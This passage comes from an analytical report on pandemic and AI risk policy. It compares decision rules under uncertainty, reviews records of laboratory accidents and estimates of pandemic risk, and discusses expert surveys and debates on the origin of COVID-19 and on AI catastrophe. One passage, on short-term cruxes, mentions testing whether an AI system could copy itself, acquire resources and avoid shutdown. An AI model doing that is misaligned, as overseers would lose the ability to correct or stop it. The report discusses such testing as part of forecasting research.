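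This is also the main difficulty with the strong form of the *precautionary principle*. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes that form as putting the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requiring regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. But a ban on research also creates a potential risk. Its supporters could not prove that it would never delay a vital vaccine, and scientists could not prove that their work would never cause an outbreak, so the principle would block both the ban and the research.

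Defenders of precaution can reply that the table should include every serious danger, and that maximin still gives an answer once it does. The reply works for the laboratory example, where the upgrade avoids the worst outcome on both sides. It works less well for AI if one person fears that an advanced system will kill everyone and another fears an extinction that only such a system could prevent. Extinction is then the worst case whichever policy a government chooses, so maximin cannot decide between the policies. Gardiner's narrower principle would not apply either, since people would care a great deal about what they gave up. Defenders of precaution would have to judge which extinction is more likely, which requires the probabilities they had hoped to avoid.

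### How an extra option changes the regrets

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option can change the regrets of the existing ones. Suppose a legislator proposes closing every laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, with a loss of 2 if the risk is high and 60 if it is low. The best available loss under high risk falls from 20 to 2, which raises the regret of every existing option under high risk by 18.

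| Policy | Regret if risk is high | Regret if risk is low | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Upgrade safety | 28 | 10 | 28 |
| Broad ban | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| Close all such laboratories | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The rule now picks the ban instead of the upgrade, although it rejects the closure and nothing about the upgrade or the ban has changed. A supporter of the ban could exploit this by proposing the closure with no intention of passing it. Neither maximin nor expected loss has this problem, because each scores a policy independently of the others.

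The prospect of greater regret is a poor reason for a legislature to change its vote, though some defenders of the rule would call the change reasonable. They are right about how people feel: if the closure is really available, the government will have more to regret when it chooses the upgrade and an accident follows. One safeguard is to list only options that the government could and might actually adopt, then remove each losing option in turn and check whether the winner changes. If it does, minimax regret should not settle the matter alone.

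### How probabilities come back in

Maximin and minimax regret can be applied without agreeing on probabilities, but somebody still has to decide which scenarios to include. Suppose we add an extremely deadly virus that escapes even from upgraded laboratories, so that the losses are 1,000 for doing nothing, 400 for the upgrade and 20 for the ban. The ban is now the best option under both rules. It would be even if the chance of such a virus were one in a billion, because neither rule weights scenarios by how likely they are.

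Gardiner would consider only realistic threats. Sunstein points out that if we can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, we must know something about its probability after all. Robust decision making (RDM) faces a similar problem, since analysts who count the futures in which a policy does well are implicitly deciding how many futures of each kind to run.

The best reply is that people can agree on a rough judgment much more easily than on a precise one. People who can't agree whether the chance of an accident is 1 percent or 10 percent may still agree that it is well above one in a billion. Sunstein calls the intermediate case, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range, *bounded uncertainty*. A range is sometimes enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. For example, the earlier $1 billion safeguard was worth buying on either estimate of the risk.

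Using a range of probabilities also makes maximin less extreme. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of high laboratory risk is between 20 and 50 percent. A cautious government can calculate each policy's expected loss at the least favourable point in that range, which gives 45 for doing nothing, 20 for the upgrade and 24 for the ban. It should then choose the upgrade, which has the lowest of these losses. Even if the range starts at zero, this rule favours the ban only if the range extends above 75 percent. A legislator who supports the ban on precautionary grounds should therefore explain why a probability that high should be taken seriously.

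## What records of laboratory accidents and animal spillovers show without COVID-19

If the case for safer laboratories holds with COVID-19 left out of the data, people can accept it without conceding anything about Wuhan. Many laboratory accidents happened before 2020, so the case can be tested on those, but it is hard to estimate from them how often a laboratory might start a pandemic.

### Four escapes

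In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in north-east China, then spread through the Soviet Union and around the world. Viruses of this type had died out in people about 20 years earlier. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new virus was closely related to strains from 1949 and 1950. Influenza viruses change quickly as they spread, so the match suggests that somebody had stored this one since about 1950.

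How the virus got out is still disputed. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, think it nearly certain that people introduced it. They list deliberate release, an accident in weapons-related research and a faulty live vaccine as reasonable explanations. The vaccine theory has some support because many samples were sensitive to temperature, a trait that researchers select for when they weaken a virus for a vaccine. Dhawan and colleagues treat an accidental release during laboratory work as established, which goes further than their evidence. Fouchier points out that scientists were testing both weakened and ordinary strains on people at the time, and that containment was limited. If a vaccine trial was the source, better containment inside laboratories would not have prevented the release.

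The source is much clearer in the smallpox case in Birmingham, England. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox in 1978 after working one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She had apparently never entered the laboratory, and nobody has established how the virus reached her.

Within a year of the end of the 2003 SARS epidemic, six people caught the virus in laboratories: one in Singapore, one in Taipei and four at a single institute in Beijing. The Singapore case was a student studying West Nile virus, using samples that also contained SARS virus. The Taipei case was a researcher who cleaned up a leaking waste bag in a hurry, without proper protective equipment, and then flew to a conference, but neither the researcher nor the student infected anyone else.

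One of the Beijing laboratory infections did spread. A student who did not work with SARS fell ill in March 2004 and took a train home, where her mother caught the virus and died. The student also infected a nurse, who infected five more people. Officials quarantined 747 people and stopped the outbreak at 11 cases, including the other three laboratory infections.

A 2019 leak from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, infected far more people than the SARS escapes did. The factory made animal vaccines against brucellosis, a bacterial disease. In July and August it used expired disinfectant, and live bacteria escaped in its waste gas. The wind carried them to a veterinary institute and nearby neighbourhoods. Of the 68,571 people tested by the end of November 2020, 10,528 were positive, and officials reported no deaths. Brucellosis rarely passes between people, so this accident could not have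 become a pandemic.

Scientists had not made any of these four pathogens more dangerous, so a ban on gain-of-function research would not have prevented the accidents. Parker, the students in Singapore and Beijing, and the residents of Lanzhou were not knowingly working with the pathogen that infected them, so safeguards that cover only the people doing an experiment would not have protected them.

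### What the accident reviews count

No worldwide register of laboratory accidents exists, so reviewers compile lists from journals, official records and news reports. Manheim and Lewis found 71 incidents between 1975 and 2016. They included deliberate releases as well as accidents, but only incidents involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. Their search was not systematic, and they describe the result as a considerable underestimate. Only three of the 71 appeared in a 2019 review of medical papers.

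Many of the known US incidents come from safety records for 2003 to 2006 that a group called the Sunshine Project requested from universities. Accidents therefore cluster in those years partly because the group looked there. The list also has mistakes, such as classing smallpox as a bacterium, so it is more useful for showing that serious accidents happen than for comparing pathogens.

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections among laboratory workers and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, found by searching a medical database and three specialist sources. Procedural errors caused 69 percent of the infections. But half of the infections involved one kind of salmonella, and 109 of those came from one US outbreak in teaching and clinical laboratories. Few of the 309 infections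 could have started a pandemic. Serious accidents are more likely to be published, so the 2.6 percent death rate is probably too high for laboratory infections in general.

The totals depend heavily on how researchers search for cases. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period by three years, to 2024, and found 712 infections. A single event can also skew comparisons between countries. In *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025), China accounts for 89 percent of all cases since 1974. Without the Lanzhou outbreak, its share would be about 7 percent. The United States has the most incidents, 162 against China's 19, but it also has more public records to search.

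Canadian laboratories must report incidents by law, so their records give a rough idea of how much these reviews miss. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 361 confirmed exposures from 2016 to 2022. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* reports three confirmed infections in that year alone, whereas Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada over 21 years.

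Even compulsory reporting misses accidents that nobody notices. Routine blood tests sometimes show that a laboratory worker had an undetected infection, and genetic evidence can reveal unreported escapes. *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* describes close relatives of a common laboratory strain in rivers, on food plants and in patients, and infers that the strain has escaped several times.

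### How many laboratories there are

Calculating an accident rate also requires a count of laboratories. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 3 (BSL-3) covers many serious diseases that spread through the air, and level 4 (BSL-4) covers the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola.

Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University map the world's BSL-4 laboratories. Their first map, in 2021, showed 59, and Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19's origins, experts say it's time to tighten up biosecurity* presented it as a reason for reform whatever the origin of COVID-19. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023) reports that the total, which includes laboratories planned or under construction, had grown by ten in two years. Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying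 deadly viruses, mapping project finds* reports that 51 already exist. About three-quarters of those in operation are in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*.

More laboratories mean more chances for an accident, but a map of BSL-4 sites leaves out most of the places where the known escapes began. Five of the six SARS infections came from BSL-3 facilities, and the Lanzhou bacteria came from a factory. Nobody knows exactly how many BSL-3 laboratories there are, but *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* puts the number at several thousand, including 1,362 in the United States in 2008. The 2023 map added some BSL-3 laboratories that take extra precautions, which are more relevant to influenza and coronavirus research.

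### The record of natural emergence

Diseases emerge from animals far more often than they are known to escape from laboratories. In a 2008 paper in Nature, Kate Jones and colleagues counted 335 emergences of infectious disease in people between 1940 and 2004, including new drug-resistant strains of familiar microbes. About 60 percent of these, or roughly 200, came from animals, and almost three-quarters of that group came from wildlife.

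Animal spillovers have done much more harm than laboratory escapes. The natural SARS epidemic infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800, while the laboratory escapes that followed infected 13 and killed one. According to Fouchier, natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the past century.

The comparison is less certain than these numbers make it seem, because people may wrongly blame nature for a laboratory accident. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. A Russian president admitted what had happened 13 years later.

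Some outbreaks remain hard to classify as laboratory accidents or animal spillovers. In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched one that a local laboratory used in diagnostic tests, and it had barely changed since 1963. Many investigators concluded that it had escaped from a laboratory. They became less sure after an almost unchanged virus caused further outbreaks from 2000, when few laboratories still used it. The known toll of laboratory accidents depends heavily on whether this epidemic is counted as one.

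A government that cared only about the number of outbreaks would spend most of its prevention budget on spillover. Laboratory safety can still be worth funding, because a laboratory is a small, known place where a government can require precautions. It can hardly do the same for every contact between a person and a bat.

### From infections to the chance of a pandemic

None of the accident reviews says how likely a laboratory is to cause a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby tried to estimate this in 2014 for laboratories that make new, transmissible influenza viruses:

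1. US laboratories registered to hold especially dangerous agents reported four infections at BSL-3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.
2. If a worker caught a transmissible influenza virus, it would have a 5 to 60 percent chance of spreading out of control.
3. Multiplying these gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.
4. The pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected.

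They put the possible death toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure seems to be an error, since their inputs give about 17 million. Their expected toll of at least 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year also fits 17 million.

The infection rate is also uncertain. The 2,044 laboratory-years include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, because separate figures for BSL-3 are not public, so the true BSL-3 rate should be higher. With only four infections, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from the US infectious-disease institute's own laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 1 percent per full-time worker per year, and would mean a 0.05 to 0.6 percent annual chance of a pandemic for each worker.

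Fouchier started from the same four infections and adjusted for conditions in his laboratory in Rotterdam. The replies below come from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

| Adjustment by Fouchier | Divides the risk by | Reply by Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time in a laboratory |
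| None of the four infections was viral, so he assumes fewer than one | 4 | He drops the bacterial infections but keeps the bacterial laboratories in the total |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Many workers in the original data were already vaccinated |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Many already received prompt treatment too |
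| Infected staff would shed less virus | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic, even if staff get the drugs quickly |
| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Ferret-adapted viruses spread less well | 2 | Researchers justified the work by saying that ferrets help predict spread in people |

Together these adjustments divide the risk by about 40 million, so two calculations based on the same accident record can produce estimates as far apart as one pandemic in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years and less than one in 33 billion.

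The objection about missing viral infections is partly statistical. If no infections occur in N laboratory-years, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the rate is 3/N, not the 1/N that Fouchier used. N should also count only years in laboratories that work on viruses, and nobody has published that number. Viral infections had happened in laboratories elsewhere, including the SARS cases in Asia.

A larger problem is that several safeguards depend on someone noticing the exposure. If staff notice every exposure, drugs and quarantine together reduce the risk by a factor of 500. If they miss one in ten, the two measures can reduce it at most tenfold, even if they work perfectly in the other cases. Missing that many is realistic, since Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a simulation in which the chance of missing an infection was 5 to 15 percent. They add that in three incidents at the US Centers for Disease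 Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-security laboratory without realising what it contained. The recipients had no reason to take the precautions used in Rotterdam.

Fouchier is also right that four bacterial infections in ordinary laboratories are weak evidence about a specialised influenza laboratory, and that airtight cabinets must reduce the risk by some amount. When another critic, Lynn Klotz, challenged his result, Fouchier objected in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015) that Klotz had not justified any alternative adjustment for these precautions. Each side was asking the other for data that nobody had collected. But multiplying eight adjustments, several of them guesses, gives a result far more precise than the evidence allows, and I would not rely on any figure in the billions of years for a process that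 involves people.

In 2016 the consultancy Gryphon Scientific finished an assessment for the US government that focused mainly on how much riskier modified viruses would be than unmodified ones, because too little was known about human error in laboratories to estimate how often a pandemic would occur. Such a comparison can help a regulator rank experiments by risk, but it does not show whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

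The later estimate for modified bird flu, about 2.5 percent over five years across 14 laboratories, works out to 0.036 percent per laboratory per year, which is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. This agreement would be stronger evidence if better accident data had become available between the two estimates.

### Too few pandemics to count

There have been too few laboratory-caused pandemics to settle the disagreement by counting them. The only candidate between 1975 and 2019 is the 1977 influenza. If it counts, the average is about 0.2 per decade, close to Alexander's starting forecast, but a single event is compatible with rates from about 0.006 to 1.2 per decade. If the 1977 virus came from a vaccine trial and does not count, the range is zero to about 0.7. The record therefore cannot show whether such pandemics are a negligible danger or should be expected within a few decades.

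Even on the estimates of Lipsitch and Inglesby, two leading critics, nature was probably a larger pandemic threat than the laboratories, though not by the "orders of magnitude" that Fouchier claimed. The US government identified 18 projects that its 2014 funding pause might affect. If each project involved one laboratory, their combined risk would be roughly 0.2 to 2 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent for a natural influenza pandemic. The gap would narrow if the number of such laboratories grew.

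Fouchier's estimate also supports the case for safeguards. Five of the adjustments in the table describe precautions: the cabinets and training, vaccination, drugs, reduced shedding and quarantine. By his figures, they reduce the risk by a factor of about 1.4 million. Without them, the same ten-person laboratory would have up to a 0.004 percent chance each year of an infection that spreads. If every such infection started a $10 trillion pandemic, which Fouchier thinks unlikely, the expected loss would be as much as $430 million a year. If one in a hundred did, the expected loss could still exceed $4 million a year.

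Fouchier wanted the research to resume only in laboratories with precautions comparable to his. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted funding to stay paused until independent assessors had measured the risk. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were enough, and the answer could justify or rule out a ban. But five years before COVID-19, both already had reason to want strong safeguards wherever the work continued.

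This agreement covers only laboratories working with viruses that could cause a pandemic. A teaching laboratory that handles salmonella poses almost no pandemic risk, so preventing ordinary infections has to justify the cost of upgrades there. The reviews show that these infections happen, but without knowing how many people do the work, nobody can calculate how much an upgrade would save.

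## Whether surveys and structured debates settle disputed questions

A government facing a dispute like the one between Fouchier and his critics could survey many experts, or ask the two sides to argue until they agree. If either method worked reliably, it would often make sense to delay a decision for a few months to try it. If neither does, governments have a stronger case for acting despite the disagreement. Researchers have tried both methods on the origin of COVID-19 and the danger from advanced AI.

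### What experts believe about the origin

The survey that asked experts how a confirmed accident would change their estimate of future risk also asked what they thought had happened. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, ran the survey. Ackerman and colleagues invited 1,138 researchers and got usable answers from 168 (15 percent) in 47 countries. All but 16 of the respondents were epidemiologists or virologists. Answers were anonymous, and the team left out countries with little political freedom, including China and Russia, to reduce the risk of pressure on respondents.

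On average, the experts gave a natural origin a 77 percent chance and a research-related accident a 21 percent chance. A quarter put the chance of a natural origin at 96 percent or more, while one in five gave at least even odds to some other explanation. The answers of virologists, who might have a motive to clear their own field, did not differ significantly from those of epidemiologists. But with about 75 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

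The median expert gave a natural origin a 90 percent chance, which was higher than the average estimate. In the earlier example, the broad ban on risky experiments was better than doing nothing if the chance of a laboratory origin was above one in six. A government that used the experts' average of 21 percent for a laboratory accident would therefore adopt the ban, but one that used the median expert's estimate of at most 10 percent would not.

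Critics questioned how much the respondents knew. Medical Brief reports that one in three claimed to know of a paper that the survey team had invented as a check. Only 22 percent knew of DEFUSE, a 2018 research proposal involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Many supporters of a laboratory origin treat the proposal as central evidence. Respondents could also recommend other experts for the survey, and those experts may have shared their views.

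Seth Baum, who co-wrote the survey, replied that people who knew the earlier studies did not give significantly different answers about the origin than those who did not. This is a fair defence against the charge that ignorance tilted the result, but the finding is a little worrying, because we hope that reading the evidence affects people's conclusions.

Only 12 percent of the experts said that no more research was needed, and 51 percent said that major gaps remained.

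### What they would do with an answer

Ackerman and colleagues also asked whether a firm answer about the origin would change the experts' views on three areas of policy: preventing the first human infection, stopping its spread and limiting the harm from a pandemic. If the origin turned out to be natural, fewer than half would change their views in any of these areas. If it turned out to be an accident, 74 percent would change their views on preventing the first infection, 66 percent on stopping the spread and 54 percent on limiting the harm.

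The experts mostly wanted more aggressive measures whether an accident or a natural origin was confirmed, so these results may count less against the claim that the origin doesn't matter for policy than they seem to. Across the six questions, an average of 94 percent of those who made specific suggestions favoured doing more. The origin mainly affected where they would act. To prevent first infections, they most often mentioned laboratory safety procedures and research on dangerous pathogens after a confirmed accident, and live-animal markets and contact with wildlife after a confirmed natural origin.

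An expert who already wants safer laboratories, and would want them even more after a confirmed leak, counts in the survey as someone whose views would change. The survey did not ask whether any safeguard would be worth its cost whichever origin was true, so it can't test the biosafety claim directly. But it suggests that the origin would affect how experts divide a limited budget between laboratories and markets.

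### A debate for $100,000

In a debate, unlike a survey, each side has to answer the other. Saar Wilf, an entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which applies Bayes's theorem to disputed questions and had concluded that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He and Peter Miller, a programmer who thought the origin was natural, each staked $100,000 on a debate, which Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) describes. They argued on video for about 15 hours over three sessions. Two scientifically trained judges, accepted by both sides, spent roughly 100 hours on the case, and both decided for Miller. Wilf said the debate had not changed his mind, and Rootclaim's updated analysis raised the probability of a laboratory origin. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he complained that the judges had in effect averaged his cautious numbers with Miller's extreme ones. Alexander,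 who was only watching, moved from about even odds to 90 percent for a natural origin, and stayed there after answering many objections in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*.

Debates may therefore be more useful for informing undecided people than for converting committed ones. Even the undecided did not agree closely. Both judges, as well as Alexander and another blogger, favoured a natural origin, but their odds differed by a factor of about 50, enough to turn an 80 percent chance of a laboratory origin into about 7 percent.

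Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction, also studied the question around this time and, according to Alexander, put the chance of a natural origin at about 75 percent. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024) notes that the philosopher John Halstead commissioned the work. Halstead also had the idea for the expert survey. The superforecasters listed the Rootclaim debate among the sources they found most interesting.

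The survey, the debate and the forecast all favour a natural origin, but they are not independent because they relied on much the same public evidence. If China's withheld records pointed to a laboratory, all three could be wrong.

### An eight-week attempt to agree about AI

Disputes about AI risk are harder to judge because they concern the future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

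This may have been because the participants had too many topics to cover and never engaged properly with the arguments about AI. The institute therefore organised an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

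The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks in spring 2023, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The table gives each group's median.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
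|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI surpasses human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

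The concerned group's probability estimate fell slightly but was still more than 160 times as high as the sceptics' at the end. The fall was partly due to events outside the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. They also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought about the large mammals that died out after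 humans arrived.

The project shows that this disagreement can persist through a lot of careful discussion, and identifies some of the reasons. It can't show who is right, because the sceptics could have ended up at 0.12 percent whether they were correct or merely stubborn. It is also weak evidence of how much AI experts disagree in general, since the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly.

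Some sceptics thought the gap mattered less for policy than it seemed. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should get the same response as a 25 percent chance, because both were "too damn high". This is right for some measures but not for all. With a world population of 8 billion, the sceptics' 0.12 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 10 million lives, and the concerned group's 20 percent chance means 1.6 billion. A safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk would save about 1 million lives in expectation on the sceptics' figure and 160 million on the concerned group's. If the safeguard also caused 5 million deaths by delaying medical advances, it would be worthwhile only on the concerned group's figure.

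### The search for short-term cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find cruxes, in this case questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 percent.

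A question with an average this small could still change some minds considerably, though people shouldn't expect it to settle the dispute. To show how their measure works, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned person who starts at 25 percent and has a crux with a 20 percent chance of coming true. If it does, their estimate falls to about 6 percent, and if it doesn't, it rises to about 30 percent. By their measure, even this question is only about 5 to 10 percent as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen.

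The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. An answer that would reassure one group might therefore not change the other's view. Many popular topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects and its progress on many kinds of task, were not strong cruxes for either group.

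One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because group members would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. But this also means agreement could spread through a group without each member examining that evidence.

### Whether events narrow the disagreement

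The obvious objection to these results is that eight weeks of discussion is a poor test, because people change their minds in response to events. The sceptics themselves said that they generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

The main cruxes run until 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have published a formal check of them yet. The closest thing is a review of 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had been answered by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. For example, the institute reported that superforecasters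 had given AI a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent, of the gold-medal result it went on to achieve at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

This is a reason to trust the specialists somewhat more about how fast AI will improve. It is weaker evidence that they are right about extinction, because both sides of the adversarial collaboration already expected very powerful AI by 2100. A sceptic can accept that such AI will arrive sooner and still doubt that it would kill everyone.

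There is better evidence that events have narrowed the disagreement about how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, its 2025 report on the panel, attributed about half of all the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question it had asked nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups therefore fell by about half.

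Nobody had organised a debate between them, but AI had advanced quickly in the meantime. In the same survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours.

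The reply is right about some disputes, but two people can agree that AI will matter as much as electricity and still disagree completely about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Events can also push people further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question a *divergent crux* if its answer should, on average, increase a disagreement. And partisans may interpret the same events differently. After the Rootclaim debate, Wilf and his partner thought it an "interesting coincidence" that all the new evidence favoured their side, while Miller had an answer to each item.

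Even when events lead people to agree, they may take too long. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform skilled professionals at almost all non-physical work. If that agreement came, the median expert expected it around 2050. Agreement about catastrophe could come later still, or only after the catastrophe had begun. A government that wants to persuade the sceptics sooner would probably do better to fund tests of dangerous abilities than another round of debate.

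## Biosafety measures that hold under either origin, and those that do not

Some reforms make sense wherever COVID-19 came from, but others depend on its origin, which surveys and debates have not settled. Many people who work on pandemics think governments already know enough to act, but they overstate the case when they say the same reforms make sense whichever origin is true.

### The argument and its opponents

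Gregory Koblentz, one of the researchers who map the world's high-security laboratories, argued to a US Senate committee in June 2024 against waiting for proof of COVID-19's origin before acting. He thought a natural spillover was most likely but could not rule out a laboratory origin. Waiting, Koblentz (2024) wrote in *Origins of COVID-19*, means "holding ourselves hostage". At the same hearing, Senator Mitt Romney said that since either origin was possible, the government should "clean up the wet markets" and "tighten the labs", according to Reason's *In Congress, Debate Rages About How To Prevent the Next Lab Leak*.

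In *The Origins of Covid-19*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, Gostin and Gronvall (2023) proposed keeping people and wild animals further apart, strengthening laboratory safety, and overseeing gain-of-function research, whatever the pandemic's origin. Vora (2026), a physician who spent nearly a decade investigating epidemics for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, wrote in *Forget about COVID-19's origins* that even if we knew which route caused the last pandemic, "the other could cause the next one".

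Moodie and Evans (2021), in *The Origin of COVID-19 and Preventing the Next Pandemic*, argued the point most carefully, by supposing each origin in turn. If the virus came from a laboratory, animals would still carry viruses that could start another pandemic. If it came from an animal, the number of high-containment laboratories would still be growing. Considering each case separately also made people's choices more consistent in Esponda and Vespa's experiments. But Moodie and Evans's argument shows only that both dangers would remain, not that any particular measure against them is worth its cost.

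An article in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, argues that the two origins "require widely different responses". According to the article, if the virus was natural, virologists can go on collecting and manipulating wild viruses, and China bears no responsibility. If it leaked, China should answer for it, and gain-of-function research should probably stop until a working regulatory system exists.

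There is reason to regulate gain-of-function research whether COVID-19 came from nature or a lab. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that the fight over this research began years before the pandemic, after two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A natural origin in Wuhan would not make those experiments safe. Some other responses, however, do depend on where the virus came from.

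The columnist David Wallace-Wells thinks the origin question is well worth answering, but he doesn't ask governments to wait for the answer before acting. In *Epidemic saga*, he calls it "an exceedingly strange perspective" to treat the cause of perhaps 20 million deaths as a sideshow. In *We've Been Talking About the Lab-Leak Hypothesis All Wrong*, he says that a 5 percent chance of a leak, or even 1 percent, would justify a public reckoning over laboratory safety, and that insisting on an answer first has been "a paralyzing standard".

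### A yardstick for each measure

A measure passes the test if its expected benefit exceeds its cost under both origins, as the sure-thing principle requires. It passes in a weaker form if only a narrower version of it meets that standard. It fails if governments would need to know the origin, or resolve some other disputed fact, to tell whether it is worthwhile.

The report's earlier estimates show roughly how much the origin changes each benefit. Under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range, the chance of a pandemic from research is just under 4 percent per decade if COVID-19 was natural and nearly 8 percent if it leaked. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, removing one-hundredth of that risk is worth about $4 billion over a decade in the first case and $8 billion in the second. Someone firmly convinced that the bottom of the range is right would value that reduction at about $160 million in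 both cases.

The risk of a natural pandemic changes less. In the earlier gamma-Poisson example, it is 0.32 per decade if COVID-19 was natural and 0.29 if it leaked. Removing 1% of that risk is worth about $32 billion and $29 billion, respectively. These figures are only as reliable as the priors behind them, but they suggest that the origin affects the value of laboratory measures much more than that of wildlife measures.

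### Inspection, containment and location

Three proposals for inspection overlap. Alex Tabarrok, who thinks the pandemic's origin does matter "on the margin", suggested on Marginal Revolution a biological counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect high-containment laboratories unannounced. Billauer's *Does It Really Matter How the COVID-19 Pandemic Started?* calls for mandatory outside inspections of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, designed to avoid casting blame. Koblentz wants an independent US agency to investigate accidents and run a no-fault system for reporting them. Its authority would extend to privately funded work, which he says largely escapes US oversight of research that could be misused. Private companies do about a quarter of US research on human pathogens.

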